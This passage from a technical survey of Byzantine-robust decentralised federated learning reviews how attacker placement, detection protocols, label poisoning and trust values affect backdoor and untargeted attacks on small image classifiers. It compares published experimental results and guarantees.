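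Nodes can also agree on one random draw and keep it. In *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026), all nodes agree on a random seed, from which each node computes the same division into committees of about ln *n* members. The committees form a tree and together compute an approximate median of all the nodes' values without revealing any individual value. The method tolerates fewer than *n*/4 Byzantine nodes, and Touat and colleagues tested it with up to a million participants. Because the nodes draw the seed only once, the method, like the shuffled ring in *Basil*, assumes that the attacker chose its nodes before the draw. RPEL draws new peers in every round, which protects against an attacker who switches nodes between rounds.

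None of these methods works if an attacker can create identities freely. If each of the 100 Byzantine nodes registers nine more identities, 1,000 of the 1,900 in the network are Byzantine, and on average more than half of a uniform sample is Byzantine. Belal and colleagues exclude such attacks from their model. Brahms and its successors assume a mechanism that requires nodes to use resources to participate, such as computational puzzles or a virtual currency.

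## Experiments with chosen and random positions

When nodes keep fixed links instead of drawing new peers, an attacker who can choose which nodes to corrupt has an advantage over faults that strike at random. Gabrielli and Tolomei measured this advantage by changing only the positions of the Byzantine nodes, keeping their number, the network and the attack the same. In their main tests, 50 nodes, five of them Byzantine, train for 30 rounds to classify handwritten digits (MNIST). The honest nodes take plain weighted averages, so the results show how far false values spread when no robust rule limits them.

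### A measure of exposure

Each node gives its neighbours the same weights as in ClippedGossip and keeps the rest for its own value. Let *W* be the matrix of these weights. The entry of $W^t$ in row *i* and column *k* is the share of node *i*'s value that comes from node *k* after *t* rounds of averaging. For a Byzantine set *B* and a run of *T* rounds, Gabrielli and Tolomei define the exposure as

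$$\Phi_T(B) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\,\sum_{k \in B}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} (W^t)_{ik}.$$

This is the total mixing weight that flows from the Byzantine nodes to an average honest node over the run, either directly or through other nodes. It depends only on the network, the positions and the length of the run, so a designer can compute it without training a model.

In a star network of ten nodes, a hub is linked to the nine others, and every link has weight 1/10. A Byzantine hub supplies a tenth of every other node's value in each round, so the exposure is 1.0 after ten rounds and 3.0 after 30. If an outer node is Byzantine, only the hub receives its value directly, and the exposure is 0.42 after ten rounds and 2.1 after 30. Position therefore makes a larger relative difference in short runs.

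The columns of *W* sum to one, as the rows do, so every Byzantine node has the same total weight to distribute. The exposure counts only the part that goes to honest nodes, so it is highest for well-connected Byzantine nodes that are far from one another.

### Six networks with the same number of attackers

Gabrielli and Tolomei compared random positions with the most exposed ones that a computer search could find. All six of their networks have between four and five neighbours per node on average, so differences in density cannot explain the results:

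- In the *core–periphery* network, ten core nodes have many links, and the other 40 have few, mainly to the core.
- In the *scale-free* network, nodes join one at a time and prefer to link to nodes that already have many links.
- The *uneven communities* are five groups of ten nodes, with few links between groups and large differences in the number of links per node.
- In the *geometric* network, nodes lie at random points in a square and have links to those nearby.
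- The *ring of cliques* has ten fully linked groups of five, and single links join the groups in a ring.
- The *dragonfly* has the same ten groups, but each has links to four others.

The experiments used two attacks. In the untargeted attack, every Byzantine node adds the same large random vector to its parameters. In the backdoor attack, the Byzantine nodes put a small white square in the corner of a fifth of their training images and label these images as zeros. The backdoor succeeds on a test image if the square makes an honest node classify another digit as a zero. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points and the backdoor's success rate in per cent, averaged over the honest nodes and five runs.

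| Network | Accuracy loss, random | Accuracy loss, most exposed | Backdoor success, random | Backdoor success, most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core–periphery | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17.0 | 60.6 |
| Scale-free | 14.1 | 20.5 | 19.7 | 59.5 |
| Uneven communities | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 64.7 |
| Geometric | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32.3 | 48.9 |
| Ring of cliques | 18.2 | 21.2 | 38.6 | 44.0 |
| Dragonfly | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41.4 | 45.3 |

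The untargeted attack causes a loss of about 21 points on every network when the attacker holds the most exposed positions. At random positions the loss varies from 13 to 20 points across networks, so the layout of the network matters far more for random faults than for an attacker who can choose positions.

The backdoor results are more worrying for a designer who tests only random positions. The core–periphery network, the scale-free network and the uneven communities are the three safest of the six when positions are random, but the three most vulnerable when the attacker chooses them.

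Each figure in the random columns is the average of five draws, so it reflects a typical draw. An average-case guarantee also has to cover unlucky draws, and five are too few to measure those. Gabrielli and Tolomei did compute the exposure of 5,000 random sets on each network, and the positions from their search were always at the extreme upper end. Random faults would therefore seldom hit positions as bad as these.

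The exposure measure leaves out training, data and the details of the attack. In a direct test on the ring of cliques, the honest models strayed further from the course they followed without an attack as exposure increased. The backdoor results support the measure better, because the direct test compared only four sets of positions and because the measure's derivation assumes a different kind of attack from a backdoor.

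### Networks with hubs

In the core–periphery network, hubs make random placement a poor guide to the effect of chosen placement. Core nodes have about 11 neighbours on average, and peripheral nodes have fewer than three. If five core nodes are Byzantine, they make up about 28 per cent of the peripheral nodes' neighbours, compared with 10 per cent for five random nodes. A random draw of five nodes contains no core nodes in 31 per cent of cases, and three or more in fewer than 5 per cent.

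Robust aggregation rules do not remove the vulnerability to Byzantine nodes in well-connected positions. Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel (2024), in *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning*, trained a digit classifier on a scale-free network of 128 nodes whose Byzantine members sent random vectors. With Krum, accuracy was 95 per cent without attackers and 87 per cent when a random 30 per cent of the nodes were Byzantine. When the best-connected 25 per cent were Byzantine, accuracy was 5 per cent with Krum and 15 per cent with the geometric median, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

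The collapse is to be expected from the share of honest nodes' neighbours that are Byzantine. In the standard approximation for networks that grow this way, the best-connected fraction *q* of all nodes receives a fraction √*q* of the honest nodes' links. If the best-connected 15 per cent are Byzantine, they make up 39 per cent of the honest nodes' neighbours, and in the experiment both rules still reached 89 per cent accuracy. If the best-connected 25 per cent are Byzantine, they make up 50 per cent, and neither rule can be expected to work without an honest majority in the neighbourhood. If 30 per cent of nodes are Byzantine at random positions, they make up only 30 per cent of the neighbours.

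Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, also found that a scale-free network was the most vulnerable of three types, which they attributed to its hubs. Their comparison is less controlled, because the scale-free network had 576 links and the Erdős–Rényi network had 166.

### Networks whose links follow distance

On geometric networks the best-connected nodes are often close together, so an attacker gains little by corrupting them. In Gabrielli and Tolomei's tests, corrupting the five nodes with the most neighbours caused a loss of 15.3 points, almost the same as corrupting nodes at random positions. Choosing nodes by eigenvector centrality, which is high for nodes whose neighbours also score highly, caused a loss of only 9.1 points, so a poor selection rule can do worse than chance. Choosing positions that were far apart caused a loss of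 18.4 points, and choosing the most exposed positions caused a loss of 20.6.

The rule of spreading attackers out comes from Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning Networks*. They trained a classifier of clothing images on 25 nodes, five of which trained on deliberately distorted images. On geometric networks with evenly spread data, final accuracy was 19.6 per cent with the attackers spread out, 22.3 per cent with random positions and 34.8 per cent with the attackers at the most central nodes. On Erdős–Rényi networks the three choices differed by less than 1 per cent, because most nodes have a similar number of neighbours and any two are only a few links apart. The differences disappeared as the networks came close to having every possible link.

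Random placement is thus a reasonable guide for dense networks with evenly distributed links and for the dragonfly, but a poor one for networks with hubs and, to a lesser degree, for those whose links depend on distance. Many networks that grow without a plan have one of these last two features.

### Longer runs, partial knowledge and failing links

An attacker's choice of position can speed up an attack more than it adds to the final damage. Syros and colleagues corrupted three of 60 nodes and measured how often a backdoor succeeded at different stages of training. When the model had reached 90 to 93 per cent accuracy, the backdoor succeeded about twice as often from well-connected positions as from random ones. At 97 per cent accuracy, the backdoor was highly successful from any position. The star network shows the same pattern, as the hub's exposure is more than twice that of an outer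 node after ten rounds but only 1.4 times as high after 30. The 30-round results of Gabrielli and Tolomei may therefore overstate the gap between chosen and random positions for long runs under plain averaging.

The longer paper by Piaseczny's group, *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025), supports this reading. On sparse scale-free networks, final accuracy was 21.1 per cent when attackers held random positions and 19.3 per cent when they held the most central ones, but the randomly placed attackers needed more rounds to bring accuracy down to that level.

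Gabrielli and Tolomei assume that the attacker knows the whole network and that its links never change. Syros and colleagues relax the first assumption by letting the attacker see only 12 of the 60 nodes and choose among them. With evenly spread data, this attacker did consistently worse than one who saw the whole network, but by the end of training its backdoor still succeeded on 98 per cent of images, compared with 99 per cent for the attacker with full knowledge. Hiding the layout is probably a weak defence in a long training run.

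Changing the network after the attacker has chosen positions helps more. Piaseczny and colleagues let nodes and links fail at random after the choice. On geometric networks, final accuracy under a refined version of their attack rose from 21.9 per cent with few failures to 27.6 per cent with many. On sparse scale-free networks, random positions led to the lowest final accuracy in three of the four settings. A position that was good for the attacker in the original network may be cut off in the new one.

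All these networks are small, with 25 to 128 nodes, and most of the tasks are classifying images of digits or clothing. Gabrielli and Tolomei used only MNIST and spread the images evenly over the nodes. When Piaseczny and colleagues gave each node only three of the ten classes, the differences between positions shrank, and they could only guess why. These experiments do not show how large the gap between chosen and random positions would be for a large model, or for thousands of nodes whose data differ.

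### A robust rule at two sets of positions

BALANCE, a rule from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), has each node compare the values it receives with its own. In round *t* of *T*, node *i* accepts the parameters of neighbour *j* if

$$\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert \le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \lVert x_i \rVert.$$

Each node averages the vectors it accepts and mixes the result with its own vector. The threshold for accepting a vector becomes stricter over time because honest models should come closer together.

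Gabrielli and Tolomei took two of the networks from the 2024 evaluation, each with 20 nodes, four of them Byzantine. They tested the Byzantine nodes in their original positions and then in the most exposed ones. Moving the nodes raised the backdoor's success rate from 39.2 to 99.8 per cent on the Erdős–Rényi network and from 16.0 to 82.4 per cent on the ring, where each node has two neighbours. In an untargeted attack over 300 rounds, the original positions caused little loss of accuracy, while the most exposed ones caused a loss that kept growing.

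These figures do not mean that BALANCE fails as published, because the 2026 test used different settings. It used γ = 1.5 and κ = 0.5, while the original settings were γ = 0.3 and κ = 1. The test's threshold is five times as wide at the start of training and eight times as wide at the end, so a node would accept a vector of zeros during the first four-fifths of the run. The test also gives the neighbours' average a weight of three quarters instead of one half.

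At the original settings and positions, the backdoor succeeded on only 1 per cent of images on both networks, even at the worst-affected honest node. The low rate may be partly due to the attack, in which the Byzantine nodes multiplied their parameters by 20, which made them easy to reject. Nobody has tested the strict settings with the most exposed positions, which would settle the question.

The large jump on the Erdős–Rényi network seems to conflict with the finding that positions hardly matter on such networks. However, the 39.2 per cent figure comes from one fixed set of positions, not an average over random sets. A filter that accepts or rejects whole models can probably also turn a small difference in exposure into a large difference in the result.

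The 2024 paper examined positions indirectly, using three random networks, each with 20 nodes, four of them Byzantine. Links between Byzantine and honest nodes made up 16, 22 and 32 per cent of all links in the three networks, and attacks generally became stronger as this share grew. When the share rose from 16 to 22 per cent, the trimmed mean's error at the worst-affected honest node rose from 39 to 55 per cent under an attack designed against trimming, while BALANCE's error stayed at 10 to 11 per cent.

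### How published tests place the Byzantine nodes

Gabrielli and Tolomei reviewed where seven earlier papers on attacks and defences placed Byzantine nodes and found no common practice. One paper uses fully connected networks, where position is irrelevant. Another makes the highest-numbered nodes Byzantine. The paper that introduced UBAR, a filter based on distance and loss, adds Byzantine nodes to a network at random, and the BALANCE paper uses one fixed set for each network. Of the seven, only Bhattacharya and colleagues also choose the best-connected nodes.

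In tests of clipping rules, the positions of the Byzantine nodes depend on the point under study. In some networks, He and colleagues attach two Byzantine nodes to randomly selected honest ones, but in the dumbbell network they attach them to a chosen node in one group and its counterpart in the other. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* tests CS+ either with a whole group Byzantine or with four Byzantine neighbours for each node.

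Results from such different set-ups are hard to compare, even when the share of Byzantine nodes is the same. Experiments that fix the number of Byzantine neighbours per node show how a rule behaves when a bound *F* holds, but not how often random faults would break that bound or how easily an attacker could.

Gabrielli and Tolomei want security tests to state the positions of the Byzantine nodes and to search for the worst ones. Their own search does not limit the number of Byzantine nodes around any one honest node, so the positions it finds may violate the *F*-local condition that many robust rules need. They suggest adding such a limit, so that the search would show how much damage an attacker can do through position alone while the rule's assumptions still hold.

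## Guarantees that ask less: detection, limited attackers and trust information

Random placement limits how many Byzantine nodes an honest node communicates with. Other methods allow sparser networks or better accuracy without assuming anything about the nodes' positions, but they have other limitations. Some do not guarantee that training produces a usable model, some protect only against certain kinds of attack, and some need information beyond the nodes' messages.

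### Detecting an attack instead of withstanding it

Robust rules lose accuracy on uneven data even when nobody attacks. Bakshi, Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues (2024), in *VALID*, consider this a poor trade-off, because attacks take large resources and are usually absent. In their protocol, nodes train without protection and check the run afterwards. If every node is honest, they converge to the exact minimiser of the average loss. If some are Byzantine, each honest node ends with either an alarm or an *admissible* model, meaning one that honest nodes with plausible data could have produced.

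In the learning phase, the nodes run decentralised gradient descent with weighted averages, and each sends its neighbours its parameters and the gradient it used. The validation phase has three steps:

1. **Local validation.** Each node's new parameters must equal the weighted average it should have computed minus the gradient it reported, and all its neighbours must have received the same values. To check this without resending the whole run, the nodes compare hashes, which are short numbers computed from long records with a secret key. Each hash is a weighted sum of the entries in a record, so the update equation must also hold between the hashes. The nodes broadcast their hashes before they reveal their keys, so a Byzantine node cannot tailor a false record to the keys.
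2. **Global validation.** The nodes estimate everyone's gradient at the end of training. These gradients must average to zero, as they do at a minimum, and the average of their squared lengths must not exceed a bound Δ that all nodes know in advance.
3. **Agreement.** A node that finds a violation raises an alarm, and the nodes pass alarms from neighbour to neighbour.

The second step limits a Byzantine node that runs the algorithm correctly on a false loss. In the earlier example, two honest nodes have the losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x − 2)², and a Byzantine node with ½(x − 147)² moves the minimum from 1.5 to 50. The three slopes at 50 are 49, 48 and −97, and their average square is about 4,700. If Δ is 1, this raises an alarm, and the attacker can avoid one only by keeping the minimum between 0.85 and 2.15.

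The same calculation works in general. The Byzantine gradients have to cancel the honest ones, and both count towards Δ, so the squared slope of the average honest loss at any admissible model is at most *b*Δ/(*n* − *b*), or Δ/9 for 10 Byzantine nodes among 100. If Δ is close to the true heterogeneity, this bound is similar to the error floor for robust methods. Bakshi and colleagues prove that shrinking the admissible set would reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. For every admissible model, some attack makes all honest nodes accept that model, because the Byzantine nodes can behave like honest nodes with suitable data.

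Detecting a conflict between messages only requires the honest nodes to be connected to one another, whereas working out which message is true requires a majority of honest relays. If some honest nodes receive a false version of a message and others receive the true one, then two neighbours on an honest path between them hold different versions, and they raise an alarm.

To withstand *b* Byzantine nodes in any positions, the network must therefore stay connected after losing any *b* nodes. This requires at least *b* + 1 neighbours per node, compared with 2*b* + 1 for the trimmed mean. The two-group network of 100 nodes meets this condition for up to 49 Byzantine nodes, although the theorem for trimming does not cover even one. The ring of 100 nodes meets it for up to three. If 100 of 1,000 nodes are Byzantine at random positions, five neighbours per node are enough for a 99 per cent chance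 that every honest node has at least one honest neighbour, though larger groups of honest nodes could still be cut off from the rest.

When the losses are strongly convex and smooth, the squared distance to an admissible model shrinks as 1/*T* over *T* rounds, as in unprotected training. Communication is also comparable, because the hashes do not grow with the size of the model.

The drawback is that a single Byzantine node can always force an alarm, for instance by sending two neighbours different values. Because the check comes after the last round, the honest nodes then lose the whole run. Bakshi and colleagues suggest switching to a robust algorithm at that point, or removing the attackers before trying again, but the first option is unavailable on a network too sparse for robust rules. Byzantine nodes that interfere only during the agreement step can also cause some honest nodes to raise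 an alarm while others end with a valid model.

Bakshi and colleagues tested the protocol on 20 nodes in two fully linked groups of ten, with two links between the groups. The nodes trained a small neural network on handwritten digits, and each group had rotated images of different digits. Without attackers, the protocol did better than BRIDGE's median and UBAR. When one Byzantine node added random noise to its parameters, the protocol's accuracy fell as the noise grew, while the accuracy of the robust rules hardly changed. The protocol's global check did detect the attack.

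The sensitivity of that check depends on a parameter. Bakshi and colleagues tuned it on a run without attackers, choosing the most sensitive setting that raised no false alarm. In a deployed network, no one can be sure that a run is free of attackers. Random noise is also easier to detect than a false loss chosen to stay just inside the bound.

### Attackers who can only change labels

Plain averaging has no protection against a node that can send anything, but some attackers are more limited. For example, users of a secure email system who want to spoil its spam filter can mark spam as harmless but cannot change the software that computes the gradients. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2024) studies this case with a central server. A *poisoned* node follows the algorithm exactly, though any share of its training labels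 may be wrong.

Let *A* be the largest distance between a poisoned node's gradient and the average honest gradient, and let ξ be the largest distance between any honest node's gradient and that average. If *b* of *n* nodes are poisoned, the plain mean differs from the honest average by

$$\frac{b}{n}\,\big(\bar g_{\text{poisoned}} - \bar g_{\text{honest}}\big),$$

which has length at most *bA*/*n*. The error of a robust rule is at most ρξ, where ρ depends on the rule and cannot be below *b*/(*n* − 2*b*). So the plain mean has the smaller error bound whenever *A* is less than ξ*n*/(*n* − 2*b*). With 10 poisoned nodes among 100, this means that *A* may be up to 1.25 times ξ, and the limit is higher for rules with a larger ρ.

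Whether *A* is that small depends on the honest nodes' data. Peng and colleagues analyse softmax regression, a linear classifier. A wrong label changes the direction of an image's gradient, but the image itself limits the length, so the gradient cannot exceed a fixed bound. Honest gradients come close to the same bound when each node has images of only one class, so *A* and ξ are of similar size. If all nodes have similar data, ξ is small while *A* stays large, and the robust rules have the advantage.

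The next table compares the squared errors for *A* = ξ, where *p* = *b*/*n* is the poisoned share. The values omit constant factors, so they show only how the errors grow. FABA is the server counterpart of the iterative outlier scissor, and centred clipping shortens vectors that are far from a reference point.

| Rule | Error, as a multiple of ξ² | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | *p*² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
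| Trimmed mean | *p*²/(1 − 2*p*)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | *p*²/(1 − 3*p*)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | *p* | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Peng and colleagues prove that no rule in this comparison can have an error of lower order than *p*²ξ², so the plain mean is optimal up to a constant when the data are very uneven. In a longer version of the paper, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the result to noisy gradients with momentum. They also point out that the earlier optimality proofs for robust rules assume attackers who can cause unlimited disturbance.

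In the experiments, one of ten nodes was poisoned and relabelled every digit *k* as 9 − *k*, or as the digit least likely under the current model. With evenly spread data, nearly all rules came close to the accuracy without an attack. With moderately uneven data, the best rule varied from task to task. When each node had only one class, the plain mean was best, and the trimmed mean failed on neural networks. No rule matched the accuracy without an attack in that case, unsurprisingly, since the poisoned node had the only images of its class. The 2024 paper also varies the share of wrong labels. At the second most uneven of four data splits, the plain mean was best when up to 70 per cent of the poisoned node's labels were wrong, but a robust rule was better when all of them were wrong.

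When nodes train without a server, the positions of the poisoned nodes affect robust rules but, in the long run, not the weighted average. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes a mixing matrix whose rows and columns each sum to one, so every gradient has the same influence on the average model wherever its node is. The weighted average's error is of order *p*²*A*², where *p* is the poisoned share of the whole network, plus terms that depend on the network and shrink as training continues.

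A robust rule works at each node separately, so its error depends on the largest poisoned share in any honest node's neighbourhood, counting the node itself. In a *fan* of ten nodes, nine honest nodes form a line and a poisoned hub is linked to all of them. The hub is a tenth of the network but supplies a third of the values that each end node of the line combines. With *A* and ξ of similar size, the squared error is of order ξ²/100 for the weighted mean and at best ξ²/9 for a robust rule. Robust rules also need a well-connected honest subgraph, and none of the robust rules that Peng and colleagues consider meets the condition of their theorem in the fan.

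The experiments used three networks of ten nodes, one of them poisoned: a fan, a line that the poisoned node cuts in two, and a denser *two-castle* graph. The nodes classified digits or, in a harder task, colour photographs in 100 classes. When the data were spread very unevenly across the nodes, the weighted mean was best on the line and the fan, where several robust rules lost much of their accuracy. It was also among the best on the two-castle graph. Robust rules did better than the weighted mean on the fan when the data were evenly spread, and two of them were the most accurate on the two-castle graph when the data were moderately uneven.

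Gabrielli and Tolomei found that position matters a great deal under weighted averaging, but their runs lasted only 30 rounds, and the theorem describes the error that remains after many rounds. The theorem also bounds the error only on the average loss, so it does not cover backdoors.

The guarantee for averaging no longer holds if even one attacker can do more than change labels. A poisoned node that can also change its images can make its gradient arbitrarily large, and one that can change its software can send any vector. A designer who replaces a robust rule with the mean therefore relies on every node's software being secure.

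### Trust values for links

The other methods assess a neighbour by the values it sends, so a Byzantine node that behaves like an honest node with unusual data is hard to exclude. Machines that share a physical space can have other evidence. *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Multi-Agent Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2022) assumes that in every round node *i* obtains a *trust value* $\alpha_{ij}(t)$ between 0 and 1 for each neighbour *j*. A single value may be misleading, but on average the values are above 0.5 for honest neighbours and below 0.5 for Byzantine ones.

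Each node keeps a running total for every neighbour:

$$\beta_{ij}(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\big(\alpha_{ij}(k) - 0.5\big).$$

In each round it averages its own parameters with those of the neighbours whose total is not negative, ignores the rest, and takes a gradient step. A neighbour can regain trust if its total rises again. Let *E* be the distance of the average trust value from 0.5. If the values are independent, the probability that the total has the wrong sign after *t* rounds is at most

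$$e^{-2tE^2}.$$

This probability falls so quickly that each node makes only finitely many mistakes. After the last one, the honest nodes run ordinary gradient descent among themselves and converge to the true minimiser of their average loss. The effect of earlier false values is temporary, because all parameters stay within a bounded region and the later gradient steps are large enough in total to correct it. If the losses are strongly convex and smooth, the expected squared error shrinks as 1/*T*. The honest nodes need only be connected to one another, and there may be more Byzantine nodes than honest ones.

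This does not contradict the proof that exact convergence is impossible. In the proof's four-node example, nodes 2 and 3 receive the same messages whether node 1 or node 4 is Byzantine, but their trust values would differ between the two cases.

The delay depends strongly on the quality of the evidence. In the simulation by Yemini and colleagues, 15 honest nodes faced up to 30 Byzantine nodes, each linked to every honest one. The trust values averaged 0.55 for honest neighbours and 0.45 for Byzantine ones, so *E* was 0.05. With 30 Byzantine nodes, there are 450 links between honest and Byzantine nodes. Summing the bound over these links and all later rounds gives about 3,200 rounds before it is 99 per cent certain that no honest node will trust a Byzantine neighbour again. If *E* were 0.2, about 170 rounds would be enough.

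The bound is pessimistic, however. After 100 rounds it allows an error probability of 61 per cent for each link, whereas a normal approximation gives about 0.2 per cent for the simulated trust values, which were spread evenly over an interval of width 0.6. In the simulation, the honest nodes approached the optimum even though the Byzantine nodes always sent the point furthest from it, while a version of W-MSR for several parameters did not. Nodes can reduce the early damage by collecting trust values for some rounds before they use any neighbour's parameters, but they can never be sure that they will make no more mistakes.

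Yemini and colleagues take the trust values as given and list possible sources. A robot can compare the position a neighbour reports with the strength and direction of the neighbour's radio signal, or check the neighbour's reports against camera or lidar data. Control systems can add a known watermark to their signals and look for it in the sensor readings.

Each source detects only certain kinds of dishonesty. A radio signal can expose a device that lies about its position, but not a captured robot that reports its true position and sends false parameters. The theorem assumes that the average is above 0.5 for every link from an honest robot and below 0.5 for every link from a dishonest one. If a wall distorts an honest robot's signal so that its average falls below 0.5, its neighbour will eventually ignore it permanently. Occasional random errors are harmless because they average out.

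### Identifying Byzantine neighbours by statistics

Without physical evidence, nodes can still try to identify Byzantine neighbours from their messages if they assume that all honest nodes have similar data. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* proposes a three-phase method. During a warm-up, the nodes run an existing robust algorithm until they nearly agree. Each node then tests its neighbours once and cuts its incoming links from those that look Byzantine. Finally, the nodes train on the remaining network without a robust rule.

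For the test, each node divides some unused data into two halves, computes a gradient on each half, and sends both to its neighbours. The receiving node makes a robust estimate $\hat g$ of the average gradient from the first halves and gives neighbour *j* the score

$$S_{ij} = \big(g_j^{(1)} - \hat g\big)^{\top}\, \Omega_i\, \big(g_j^{(2)} - \hat g\big),$$

where $\Omega_i$ is a scaling matrix. For an honest neighbour, the two deviations from $\hat g$ are mostly independent noise, so the score is as likely to be negative as positive. If a neighbour's data come from a different distribution, both deviations point in the same direction and the score is large and positive.

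The negative scores show how large the positive scores of honest neighbours are likely to be. The node chooses the lowest threshold *r* at which the number of scores below −*r* is at most a fraction α of the number above *r*. Suppose a node has 12 neighbours and α is 0.2. Seven scores are −3, −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the other five are between 40 and 70. At *r* = 2, one score is below −2 and five are above 2, which gives a ratio of exactly 0.2. Any lower *r* gives a higher ratio, so the threshold is 2 and the node cuts the five neighbours with high scores. The node does not need to know how many of its neighbours are Byzantine.

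Like filtering, these one-sided cuts give some nodes more influence than others. In the last phase, each node estimates its own influence and divides its gradient steps by that estimate. With enough rounds, the nodes converge to a point where the gradient of the honest nodes' average loss is zero, and their convergence rate matches that of a network without Byzantine nodes up to a constant factor.

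This exactness requires all honest nodes to draw their examples from one distribution and each Byzantine node to draw from a different one, so an honest hospital with unusual patients would count as Byzantine. A Byzantine node's average gradient must also differ from the honest one by more than the sampling noise and the error in $\hat g$, so the guarantee does not cover attacks with smaller deviations.

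The honest nodes must stay connected after some of them have wrongly cut links to each other. The paper proves this for Erdős–Rényi networks with link probability *p*. If honest nodes wrongly cut at most a share *c* of their honest links, it is enough that, for some small margin ε,

$$np\,(1 - c - \varepsilon) - \ln n$$

grows without limit. The average number of remaining neighbours must therefore exceed ln *n*, which is the threshold for ordinary connectivity. Trimming needs the higher threshold for (2*F* + 1)-robustness.

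The proof guarantees little for networks of realistic size. When a node has few Byzantine neighbours, the theorem ensures only that it wrongly cuts at most 2(ln *n*)³ honest links. With 150 nodes and *p* = 0.5, as in the experiments, this limit is 252 links, but a node has only about 75 neighbours. At that *p*, the condition can hold only in networks of about 5,000 nodes or more.

The experiments are more encouraging. In one test on handwritten digits, 30 of the 150 nodes were Byzantine and sent the honest average gradient with its sign reversed. The nodes tested their neighbours after 30 of the 500 rounds. For each of three robust rules, UBAR, the iterative outlier scissor and BALANCE, the table compares this method with using the rule throughout. Accuracies for the rules alone are those of the honest nodes' average model.

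| Robust rule | Accuracy with the rule throughout | Accuracy with identification | Honest share of the links cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 93.0% | 97.6% | 21.7% |
| Iterative outlier scissor | 10.9% | 97.4% | 11.3% |
| BALANCE | 97.2% | 97.3% | 16.8% |

Every node found all its Byzantine neighbours. Identification greatly helped the outlier scissor, which the paper explains by that method's need for an accurate count of Byzantine neighbours, but BALANCE did almost as well without identification. The difference was clearer in the slope of the average honest loss, which fell to between 0.01 and 0.1 with identification but stayed between 1 and 10, or grew, without it.

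The test became less reliable in simulations with faint attacks, and it sometimes missed Byzantine nodes when they made up at least 30 per cent of the network. The nodes also test their neighbours only once, and the theory assumes that a Byzantine node's data differ from the start. A node that behaves honestly until the test and sends false values afterwards would therefore keep its links, and the last phase has no robust rule to limit the damage.
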